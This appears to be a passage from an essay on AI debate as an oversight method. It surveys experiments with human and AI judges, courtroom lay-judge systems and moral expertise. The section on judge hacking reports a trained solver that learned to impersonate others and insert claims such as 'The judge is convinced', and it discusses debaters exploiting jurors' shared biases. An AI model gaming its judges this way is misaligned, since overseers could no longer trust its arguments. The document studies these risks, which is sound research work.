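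2. They chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements, in three turns of at most 100 words.
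4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

The first step let the researchers recruit roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs. Asking the specific question twice separated the effect of the debate from what people already knew.

Of the 92 people who judged alone, 38 (41.3 per cent) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 points. Confidence rose less after a debate, from 58 to 68.

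The debate clearly improved people's answers, but it did not make them reliable. Ninety-two people tossing coins would do as well, with 53 or more right answers, about 9 per cent of the time. People who began with a mistaken general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent, but most of their answers were still wrong. The group of 92 also had the lowest starting accuracy. The other groups that read debates started at 50 to 52 per cent and gained 4 to 11 points, too little to rule out chance.

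### Voting together and talking together

In a second condition, 127 people read a debate, answered alone and then joined a chat room with one to three others and a neutral coordinator. The coordinator ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven away from it.

Another 105 people each talked to two language models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

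Pooled votes did better, although the votes were simulated. Carro and colleagues sorted existing answers into 72 groups of three, with each group drawn from people who had read the same debate, and found the majority answer in each. They then repeated the count, giving more weight to people who had reported more confidence.

| Who decided | Number | Right before the debate or advice | Right after it | Right after discussion |
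|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a single AI adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One person reading a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People who then talked to one another | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Majority of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

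After the debate, 47 groups were correct when votes were weighted by confidence and 45 under a plain majority, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring the weighting.

Pooling helped about as much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. In the three conditions that supplied the votes, 58.6 per cent of all participants were right after reading the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority with probability

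0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 = 0.628,

and the artificial groups reached 62.5 per cent. However, a sample of 72 groups has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the match does not establish that people's errors were independent.

The voting figure counts group verdicts, whereas the discussion figure counts the answers individuals gave after talking. Unlike a mixed court, the chat groups never had to agree on a verdict. Everyone had also given a private answer beforehand, as in a first ballot, which may have made people less willing to change it.

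Carro and colleagues required panels of AI judges to agree. They gave each judge a correct or mistaken belief about the topic and put three copies of one model on a panel. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority often gave in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Discussion helped only on panels of seven that mixed different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges on these panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

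### Rhetoric and speaking order

The debaters in that experiment tried to persuade but had no instructions to use rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses them. They built debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and said who they thought was guilty.

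In most debates the researchers rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it stated first.
- **Verbosity:** the debater adds more words and detail than the argument needs.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or technical language that adds no substance.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on a flawed pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

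When the first speaker used a device, 66.9 per cent of people chose the suspect whom the first speaker accused, compared with 49.7 per cent when the second speaker used one. Using a device therefore shifted choices towards that speaker's side by an average of half this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few participants to establish an effect for any one of them.

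The design may overstate how well such devices work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the false choice or the empty jargon, although catching such tricks is the opponent's job in the original scheme. On the other hand, the researchers chose these devices in advance, and agents that train against a particular judge might find more effective ones.

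Speaking order mattered more than rhetoric. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. If everyone on a panel read the same transcript, they would all share this error, and adding members would not remove it, but half of them could read the debate in the opposite order. Carro and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sides write each round at the same time and by preparing every debate in both orders.

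Noticing a trick did not make people more accurate. Of the 297 people who read a debate with a trick in it, 88 correctly identified the side that used it. Those 88 agreed with that side less often than the other readers did (48 against 63 per cent), but were right about as often (52 against 51 per cent). The researchers gave the tricks to the truthful side as often as to the other, so distrusting the side that used one did not help readers choose the truthful side.

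The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether confident people judge debates more accurately. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who reported at least 75 points of confidence after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone in the same pool. In the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time, and more confident people were somewhat more likely to side with the debater who used a device. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore give extra weight to people whom a device has convinced. Test debates with known answers would show whether this happens.

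### Does knowing the subject help?

Liu and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with detective stories and mystery puzzles. Those who reported high familiarity were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who reported low familiarity.

This is weak evidence that experts judge debates badly. Participants rated themselves, and reading many detective stories does not make someone good at weighing evidence. Enthusiasts may also have looked for the twist that a mystery usually contains. Of 242 written explanations, 46 came from people who seemed to be hunting for clues that weren't in the story, but the researchers did not report whether these people were the enthusiasts.

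The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers tested whether four kinds of experience were related to two outcomes, and this was the clearest result, with a p-value of 0.048. If there were no real effects and the eight tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

The results give a reason not to seat people as experts just because they say they are. People who said they were familiar with a device were just as likely as others to side with the debater who used it. Experience judging or taking part in debates did not reliably improve accuracy either.

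The evidence people pay attention to may matter more than their background. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 focused on a colonel's large pockets and overlooked heel marks in the carpet. In the story of a missing quarterback, however, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. An expert who knows which evidence bears on the question could therefore help a panel by pointing it out.

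### What judges already believe

Citizens drawn at random will bring conflicting beliefs to a debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged several claims, some after a debate and some after talking to a single AI adviser. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite scientific sources.

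Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained seven percentage points from debate. With the single adviser, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent among mainstream judges but rose from 59 to 64 per cent among sceptics, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser and in 8.6 per cent of debates.

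These results are encouraging for a mixed panel, because hearing both sides moved people with opposed beliefs towards the evidence. But Rahman and colleagues studied people who judged alone, so the experiment doesn't show how sceptics and mainstream judges would change one another's answers in a discussion. Judges tended to be overconfident after both debates and single-adviser sessions, especially when they reported more than 80 per cent confidence, but their confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate.

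A judge may also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Afterwards they were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong.

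Many participants took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the AI must be correct. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by the model, to guide their checking. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without the list. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer, since the model was right 75 per cent of the time.

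Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debates, and they note that expert judges might show less of this bias. They found no clear benefit from legal or medical experience, but they analyzed accuracy across all the questions and did not check whether people with legal experience did better on the legal ones.

An AI debate gives the judge a debater who argues against each claim, which online research did not. But a panel that knows which side the AI system originally favoured could lean towards that side because the system is usually right. Organisers can avoid this by not telling the panel which side it favoured.

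### Judge hacking and juries

Judge hacking happens when debaters learn a judge's systematic errors and win by steering the argument towards them. For example, a judge who reliably favours long answers or the first speaker rewards the same tactic every time. Debaters can learn little from random errors, because a trick that works once may fail the next time.

Kenton and colleagues saw judge hacking when they trained a solver with an AI judge and no critic. The solver learned to impersonate others and to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When there was a critic, giving the solver a turn to reply made a weaker judge nearly as accurate on held-out problems as a stronger judge was without the reply.

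Some machine judges also err mostly by accepting wrong answers, which helps a debater defending a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that in 14 of the 20 settings they reviewed, at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors were of this kind.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, proposed a jury of human judges as a partial remedy in his University of Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). He develops the argument with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which calls for solutions to the problem. A jury helps when the jurors make different errors, but a majority vote can amplify a bias they share.

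Suppose a trick fools each juror 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then fools a majority of nine jurors only 10 per cent of the time. But if it fools each juror 60 per cent of the time, it fools the majority 73 per cent of the time. Training rewards the agents for finding tricks that fool most jurors, so a jury of similar people gives limited protection.

Experts could help because the same trick may work less well on them. If it fools each of six citizens 60 per cent of the time and each of three experts 20 per cent of the time, it fools a majority of the nine about 41 per cent of the time. The agents would then look for a trick that works on both groups, which should be harder to find. But experts may have their own weaknesses, such as a liking for arguments in the style of their field.

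The experiment by Carro and colleagues is an early but easy test of the jury proposal, because its debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned and were not trained against the judges. It therefore tested how juries handle ordinary arguments, not arguments that an agent has selected because they fool juries. When the AI judges on a panel used the same model and most held the same mistaken belief, majority voting preserved the mistake, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted.

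### A judge who is wrong on unknown questions

A jury is meant to reduce the judge's errors, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, suggested in a 2025 post for UK AISI that debate could instead tolerate some. In his model, the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and nobody knows which ones. An honest debater should then win only with an argument that does not depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

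The rules give the attacking side an extra power:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones the judge might get wrong.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Bob's rule may mark no more than a share ε of all questions.

Suppose ε is 1 per cent and Alice claims that a drug is safe. If her case rests on the judge's reading of one trial, Bob can mark that question, reverse the answer and win. She needs enough separate support that Bob can't undermine all of it by marking 1 per cent of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε share of questions.

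A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking it, for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. The organisers reset the copy after every question to keep its answers consistent, and test it on a sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many answers.

The difficulty is deciding which questions the 1 per cent refers to. Questions about one drug make up a tiny part of everything people ask, so Bob could mark them all and defeat even a sound argument. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running.

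Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from the questions that trained debaters would put to a judge. A judge could be right on 99 per cent of ordinary questions while the debaters steer every argument to the remaining 1 per cent. Researchers can instead measure errors on the questions that arise in debates, but they would then have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about some very strange questions.

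Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answer. One reply was that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which would allow an estimate. If a panel of citizens and experts is more accurate than judges who work alone, its answers might be used to estimate ε for those judges. The same reply suggested raising ε until the AI system can no longer do useful work, then lowering it a little. That would set ε near the highest value at which the system is still useful, which may be too low for safety.

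### Questions of value and panels with experts

All the human experiments described here used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that subjective questions could show whether a debate changes people's opinions, but not whether it improves them. They plan to study such questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness. Irving's model has the same limit. The question of whether to keep a promise to shelter a friend, for example, may have no correct answer, and without one the judge's share of errors can't be calculated.

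None of the experiments compared citizens with tested domain experts, and none put the two on one panel. Recchia and colleagues used experts to write and check questions, but not to judge. Carro and colleagues did not ask experts to check their statements. They classed the belief that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs as mistaken. A bioengineer might defend that belief by arguing that printed tissue falls short of a working organ, but would have been classed as having a wrong prior belief.

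Rank also could not affect the discussions as it might in a mixed court, because the people in the chat rooms did not know who the others were. Only 13 of the 127 changed their answers after talking. If the coordinator had introduced one member of each group as a surgeon or a physicist, more of them might have changed their answers, for better or worse.

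## Who counts as an expert when the question is about values?

A professional judge usually has nothing to gain from either side's victory, but a domain expert on a mixed panel may have a stake in the outcome or have already taken a side. A surgeon earns a living from operations, and an economist who has argued for twenty years that minimum wages destroy jobs already has a position on raising them.

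The word "expertise" covers at least three skills that matter in judging a debate. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field, such as how often an operation goes wrong in patients over eighty. Argument expertise is the ability to tell, on any topic, whether a reason supports a conclusion and whether a speaker has dodged the point. Moral expertise, if anyone has it, is the ability to judge better than other people what is right or what matters more. A professional judge should have gained some argument expertise from years of hearing cases, while a surgeon may have only subject expertise.

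### Labour courts

Criminal courts seat lay judges as ordinary citizens, but labour courts choose them for what they know. Labour courts settle disputes between workers and employers, such as whether a firm had good reason to dismiss someone. Typically a professional judge presides alongside one lay judge with experience as an employee and another with experience as an employer or manager. Machura (2016), in *Civil Justice*, gives two reasons for seating lay judges like these. They know things a lawyer does not, as farmers do in disputes about the use of rented land. They also represent the interests that regularly clash in such cases.

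In *Lay and Professional Judges in Europe's Labour Courts*, Corby, Burgess and colleagues asked 147 lay judges and 30 professional judges in Germany, Great Britain and France whether the professional still dominates when the lay judges have expertise of their own. The researchers called a judge dominant if he or she had the most influence, even if the others deferred willingly, so some of what they count as dominance may be other judges accepting good advice.

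| | Germany | Great Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One professional, one employer and one employee | The same three, but almost only in discrimination cases | Two employers and two employees; a professional joins if they cannot agree |
| What the professional knows of workplaces | Little, as a career judge | A good deal, usually as a former employment lawyer | Little, as a career judge who mostly sits elsewhere |
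| Who knows the case before the hearing | The professional | Nobody, beyond a quick look at the papers | The lay judges, who have heard it once; the professional has read the file |
| Who dominates the deliberation | The professional leads, but lay knowledge often counts | Usually the professional | The professional, when one is present |

Professional judges had the least influence where the bench most needed the lay judges' knowledge. About half of German labour cases are contested dismissals, in which the court must decide whether the employer acted reasonably. German professional judges readily admitted that they knew little about working life. One in Berlin described asking a lay judge whether a worker's conduct justified immediate dismissal.

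At the time of the interviews, British lay judges rarely heard ordinary dismissal cases. They sat mainly on discrimination claims, which depend on technical law. In dismissal cases, the higher courts had told them to ask only whether the employer's decision was within a broad range of acceptable decisions. Nearly every British professional judge could recall a case where a lay judge's workplace knowledge had changed their mind about an issue, but each could recall only one in many years.

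Knowing the case in advance seemed to matter less. German professional judges had worked on the file for weeks and had already tried to settle the dispute, while the lay judges usually saw it on the day. In Britain, the whole bench read the file together. If knowing the file were the main source of influence, British lay judges should have had more influence than German ones, but Corby and colleagues found the reverse. But in Machura's survey of German administrative courts, lay judges who had read the file got their way more often. Perhaps reading the file helps most when a lay judge has no special knowledge to offer.

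In French labour courts, the four lay judges fail to agree in about a fifth of cases, and the court then hears the case again with a professional judge. By then the lay judges know the dispute, and some of them sit in the court more often than the professional does. Many still said that the professional dominated, and one said that the professional had often decided before arriving. This is partly because of the voting rule, since the professional casts the deciding vote whenever the two employers and two employees remain split. A neutral chair between two equal camps of experts judging an AI debate would have the same power.

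These accounts come from volunteers describing their own conduct, and no researcher watched them deliberate. Several British lay judges said that other lay judges disliked contradicting the professional but that they themselves did not mind, which is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the accounts. The comparison between countries is still useful, because professionals chaired the bench in all three and yet their influence varied. Rank mattered less when the lower-ranking person knew something the decision required.

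On a mixed panel, the domain expert would have both the higher rank and the subject knowledge. Citizens would be in much the same position as a British lay judge in a discrimination case, unless the debate depended on something they knew. Suppose the agents debate whether hospitals should send cancer results by text message. The oncologist knows how much a week's delay matters, but the panel also needs to hear from someone who knows what it is like to read such a message on a train. If nobody asks about that, the oncologist's knowledge will dominate the discussion.

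### Experts who have a side

Labour courts expect each lay judge to come from either the workers' or the employers' side. A trade union official who joins the bench has to stop defending workers and may have to uphold a dismissal. Corby, Burgess and Höland, in *Employees as Judges in European Labour Courts*, interviewed 112 employee judges about this. Many in Britain and Germany said they had never felt a conflict between the two roles. Others had, especially at first, and in France the conflict was more common and lasted longer.

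French lay judges have closer ties to unions than British ones do. Until 2018 employees elected them from union lists, and unions still provide much of their training. British candidates apply as individuals, and only 14 of the 41 employee judges interviewed in Britain belonged to a union. How a court recruits its experts may therefore affect how partisan they feel, although the two countries also differ in many other ways.

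People are also bad at noticing their own bias. An earlier German survey, which Corby and colleagues cite, asked professional judges how often they noticed lay judges siding with their own group in dismissal cases. About 44 per cent said seldom or never, roughly as many said sometimes, and 10 per cent said frequently or always.

The courts deal with this by seating equal numbers from each camp, with their allegiances known to everyone. A panel on rent control could likewise include one economist who favours it and one who opposes it. But this only works when the two sides have comparable standing. If a panel on vaccine safety paired a mainstream doctor with one of the few who reject the evidence, a fringe opinion would get half the expert votes. Balancing the panel also doesn't help when all the experts have the same stake. Heart surgeons may disagree about which operation is best and still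 agree too easily that the patient needs one.

### Splitting facts from values

Another way to keep experts' values out of the verdict is to let them decide only the facts. Even in a debate that mixes facts and values, such as the one about closing a school, experts could settle how the closure would affect pupils, and citizens could decide whether to close the school.

China's courts have a split of this kind, with the roles reversed. Under a 2018 law, the most serious cases go to a panel of three professional judges and four lay judges, called people's assessors. According to China Justice Observer's *In China, What Can People's Assessors Do?* (2021), all seven vote on the facts, but the lay judges may only discuss how the law applies, not vote on it. Lay judges on ordinary three-member panels vote on everything.

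The Chinese arrangement has laypeople decide the facts, a role that the proposal for AI debates would take away from them. In a trial, the specialists' subject is the law, and an ordinary person can often judge factual questions such as who hit whom, but judging the facts in a debate about a drug takes specialist knowledge. Under either arrangement, somebody has to sort the questions between laypeople and specialists before anyone can vote on them.

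Chinese panels draw up a list of disputed factual issues before the hearing. If they cannot tell whether an issue is one of fact or law, it counts as fact, which protects the lay judges' vote. However, the professional judges usually draw up the list, and the official criteria are vague. China Justice Observer concludes that the professionals largely decide how much the lay judges get to decide.

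Miao, in *"Democratizing" Courts in an Authoritarian Polity* (2021), surveyed 98 lay judges and interviewed 40 judges in three of the courts that tried out the reform between 2015 and 2018. Many said they found it hard to separate fact from law. In practice the courts settled for a cruder division, where everyone decided on guilt but only the professional judges decided the sentence. About 60 per cent of the lay judges stayed silent throughout the trial and the deliberation, and 49 per cent thought they had no significant effect on the result.

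Much of this has little to do with the split. More than half of the lay judges surveyed were members of the Communist Party, and one judge told Miao that the court would not use an uncooperative lay judge again. A panel of citizens who can speak freely might do far better. But separating the questions is difficult regardless of politics, and Chinese courts have seldom had to do it since. China Daily reported in January 2026 that seven-member panels had sat in just over 43,000 of roughly 15 million cases with lay judges, or about 0.3 per cent.

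A mixed panel could reverse the Chinese rule for doubtful questions and give the citizens any question that is not clearly factual. Experts should not draw up the list of questions, because whoever controls the agenda can decide the outcome without persuading anyone, as a presiding judge can in a mixed court.

### Values inside a factual finding

Even a perfect list would not keep values out of the experts' half. The American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake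 inductive risk.

Suppose two AI agents debate whether a new painkiller is safe for people with weak hearts, and the experts on the panel must report either "safe" or "not safe". The experts all think there is a 90 per cent chance that the drug does not damage the heart. If H is the harm of calling a dangerous drug safe, and L is the loss to patients of being denied a safe one, then the expected harm of reporting "safe" is 0.1 × H and the expected loss from reporting "not safe" is 0.9 × L. "Safe" is therefore the better report only if H is less than nine times L.

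Two cardiologists can agree about a drug and the evidence on it but disagree about how pain compares with heart damage. One thinks heart damage is five times as bad as untreated pain and reports "safe", while the other thinks it is twenty times as bad and reports "not safe". The citizens were supposed to make that comparison, but by the time they receive a finding of "not safe", the experts have already made it for them.

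The best reply comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The cardiologists would report "90 per cent", and each citizen would apply their own ratio of H to L. Experts on the panel should therefore give a probability in the factual part of a debate instead of voting for a winner, since a vote would force them to accept or reject a hypothesis.

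Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 90 per cent is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and the evidence for that might also have been stronger. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, made the objection harder to dismiss in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which of them showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a danger. Either choice affects any probability the pathologists later report.

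Jeffrey's reply can still hold if the experts disclose such choices. Suppose the 90 per cent for the painkiller leaves out some borderline heart scans, and counting them as damage lowers it to 80 per cent. "Safe" is then the better report only if H is less than four times L. A citizen who puts the ratio of H to L at three would call the drug safe on either figure, and one who puts it at twenty would call it unsafe on either. The scans matter only to citizens whose ratio lies between four and nine. Experts therefore need to report only the choices that could change the verdict.

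Experts may not notice all the value judgments they make, because a choice that everyone in a field makes the same way hardly looks like a choice. The debate itself might help. For example, an agent arguing that a drug is dangerous has every reason to bring up the borderline scans.

### Do ethicists judge better?

If values need weighing, one might ask people who study them for a living. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have an advantage because they know the concepts and standard arguments, are practised at spotting bad inferences, and have time to think. Some people use a related argument, the expertise defence, to answer experiments showing that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral intuitions. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, they reply that laypeople's mistakes about physics don't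 make anyone doubt physics, and that trained philosophers should be more reliable about ethics.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this with pairs of moral dilemmas. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy person in front of it. The researchers varied which case came first, and the order affected participants' answers, even though it cannot affect whether the two acts are equally good or bad.

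| Who answered | Rated the two acts the same, diverting first | Rated the two acts the same, pushing first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Schwitzgebel (2011) explains that opinions about pushing are fairly firm, while opinions about diverting the trolley shift easily. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly to match. The ethicists' 25-point shift was the largest in the table, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

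In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more time to think, or expertise in these particular puzzles, made philosophers less susceptible to the order of the cases. They studied 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and told them to think about other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley dilemmas but were just as susceptible to the order. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the puzzles in the test, or a settled opinion about them, did no better. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts the same in one order and 56 per cent in the other.

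The wording of a choice affected philosophers' answers even more. One question described a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saved nobody. Half the participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. Across this question and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79 per cent when they read about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

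Some psychologists think these answers may be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the safe option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question each person answered. But people who had just read a question with the opposite wording gave less lopsided answers.

The evidence that order matters is weaker for general moral principles. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among those who saw them in the other order, 46 per cent did. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, and the order made no detectable difference. Philosophers' principles may be more stable than their verdicts on single cases.

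In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann found a small advantage for moral philosophers over laypeople when they tested both groups on five known biases. Laypeople judged an act differently depending on whether it was described as saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman, while the philosophers' judgments did not change significantly. The wording of a disease problem swayed both groups. Across all five tests, the philosophers showed a smaller effect, but the difference could have been due to chance. When a reader asked, the researchers agreed that even the laypeople's result on the swimmers would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

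These experiments tested whether ethicists' answers stayed the same when nothing relevant had changed, which is the least one would expect of an expert. They didn't test whether the answers were right, because there was no answer key. The results matter for AI debate, where speaking order already sways ordinary judges. An ethicist on the panel would probably be as easy to sway in these ways as anyone else. An opponent who restates the choice in the opposite terms might protect the panel better than an ethicist would, since people who had seen both wordings gave less lopsided answers.

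Ethicists may still be useful as experts on argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which graduate students of philosophy were substantially better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The study does not show that philosophy training caused the difference, since people who argue well may choose to study philosophy. In another study they cite, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle. Still, a panel could reasonably ask a philosopher to point out false choices and unstated assumptions, and the philosopher would not need a vote on the values to do that.

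The public may not recognise someone with a doctorate in ethics as a moral expert. Schmittat and Burgmer found in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (2020) that laypeople associate moral expertise with a virtuous character, and a doctorate is no evidence of that.

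## Do citizens on the bench make verdicts more legitimate?

Training in ethics does not seem to make people better judges of values, so expertise alone is a weak basis for settling questions of value for everyone else. Citizens may deserve seats on a mixed panel if their presence makes its verdicts more legitimate, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Surveys can test whether people accept such verdicts more readily (perceived legitimacy), but not whether they have better reason to (normative legitimacy), which requires an argument.

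### The argument from a fair chance

The normative argument has four steps:

1. A verdict binds people who never agreed to it, so whoever gives it owes them a justification.
2. Part of that justification is that they had a fair chance to share in making it.
3. They cannot all sit on the bench, but a lottery gives each of them the same chance, and no official can pick the members he or she prefers.
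4. Citizens drawn by lot therefore give a bench a standing that appointed professionals alone cannot give it.

The Dutch citizens whom Pivaty and colleagues interviewed wanted lay judges to be representative, partly to guard against one-sided decisions and partly to give everyone an equal opportunity to take part.

A defender of professional courts can reply that citizens already have a say in verdicts, because they elect the parliament that writes the law judges apply. This reply is good when the law is clear, but weaker for a debate about whether an AI system should advise someone to shelter a friend from the police, because parliaments have seldom decided what such a system should recommend.

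The chance of serving is also tiny. Yanase (2023), in *The Saiban-in (Lay Judge) Trial System and Its Democratic Impact*, puts it at 0.01 per cent a year for a Japanese citizen, or about 1 in 220 over a lifetime. A lottery therefore gives people equal chances, but most of them never take part in a verdict. Its supporters can answer that nobody's place depends on favour, but that does not apply to the German mixed court, where a committee chooses the lay judges, or to the many courts that admit only citizens. Hans and colleagues point out that the citizenship rule excludes even immigrants who have lived in a country for many years, although the courts' verdicts bind them too.

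### Presence without influence

Giving citizens a chance to sit on the bench is worth little if they have no say. Lay judges seldom change a verdict, and Hans and colleagues call their modest role "disturbing" because courts seat them to bring in the community's perspective.

Citizens can, however, share in a verdict without changing it, just as a voter shares in an election that a single vote almost never decides. How often they change the result is therefore the wrong measure. Imagine two courts in which six citizens and three professionals agree in every one of a thousand trials. In the first, the evidence was always clear, and the citizens would have acquitted if they had doubted it. In the second, the citizens would have voted with the professionals whatever the evidence. The two courts have identical records, but the citizens shared in the decisions only in the first.

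The legitimacy citizens add to a verdict therefore depends on what would have happened if they had disagreed. They need enough votes to affect the verdict and must be willing to use them. Japan's lay judges (saiban-in) have enough votes, but if they defer to the professional judges because of their rank, they lose the influence that was supposed to justify their presence.

Even citizens who never change a result might, by watching, force professionals to explain themselves. At a public meeting in November 2025, recorded in the Osaka Voluntary Action Center's *Let's Think Together About the Saiban-in System*, an Osaka District Court judge recalled that trials run by legal specialists alone had become excessively detailed. People called them "precision justice". A judge who must make a case clear to six citizens has a reason to simplify it.

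Citizens may also notice what professionals pass over. In February 2026 a Japanese court invited five former lay judges to discuss their service, and published their remarks in *Exchange of Views with Former Saiban-in* (2026). One had noticed that the victim's written statement conflicted with the defendant's testimony. Neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer pursued this, and the lay judge would have liked to question the victim directly. Another had heard a specialist explain an illness but still found it very hard to judge whether it had influenced the crime. An expert on a mixed panel could likewise give a patient, honest explanation that the citizens cannot check.

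The witness argument justifies less than the argument from a fair chance. Witnesses can make professionals more careful, but they give the public no share in the decision. Because deliberations are secret, lay judges also cannot tell the public how a professional treated them there. Citizens would be more useful as witnesses on a panel that published its discussions.

Including citizens who have no influence can even do harm. Hans (2012) notes in *What Difference Does a Jury Make?* that lay involvement can give judges some "cover" when they reach an unpopular decision. The judges deserve that cover if the citizens really shared in the decision. Otherwise it raises perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. An AI developer could gain the same cover by advertising the citizens on a panel whose experts settle every verdict.

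### What service does to the people who serve

Pivaty and colleagues describe three ways in which lay justice might raise trust. Verdicts might move closer to what the public wants, the public might see that courts take citizens' views into account, or the people who serve might think better of the courts afterwards. Research on juries, most of it from the United States, supports the idea that serving raises trust, but jurors who have a bad experience can lose trust.

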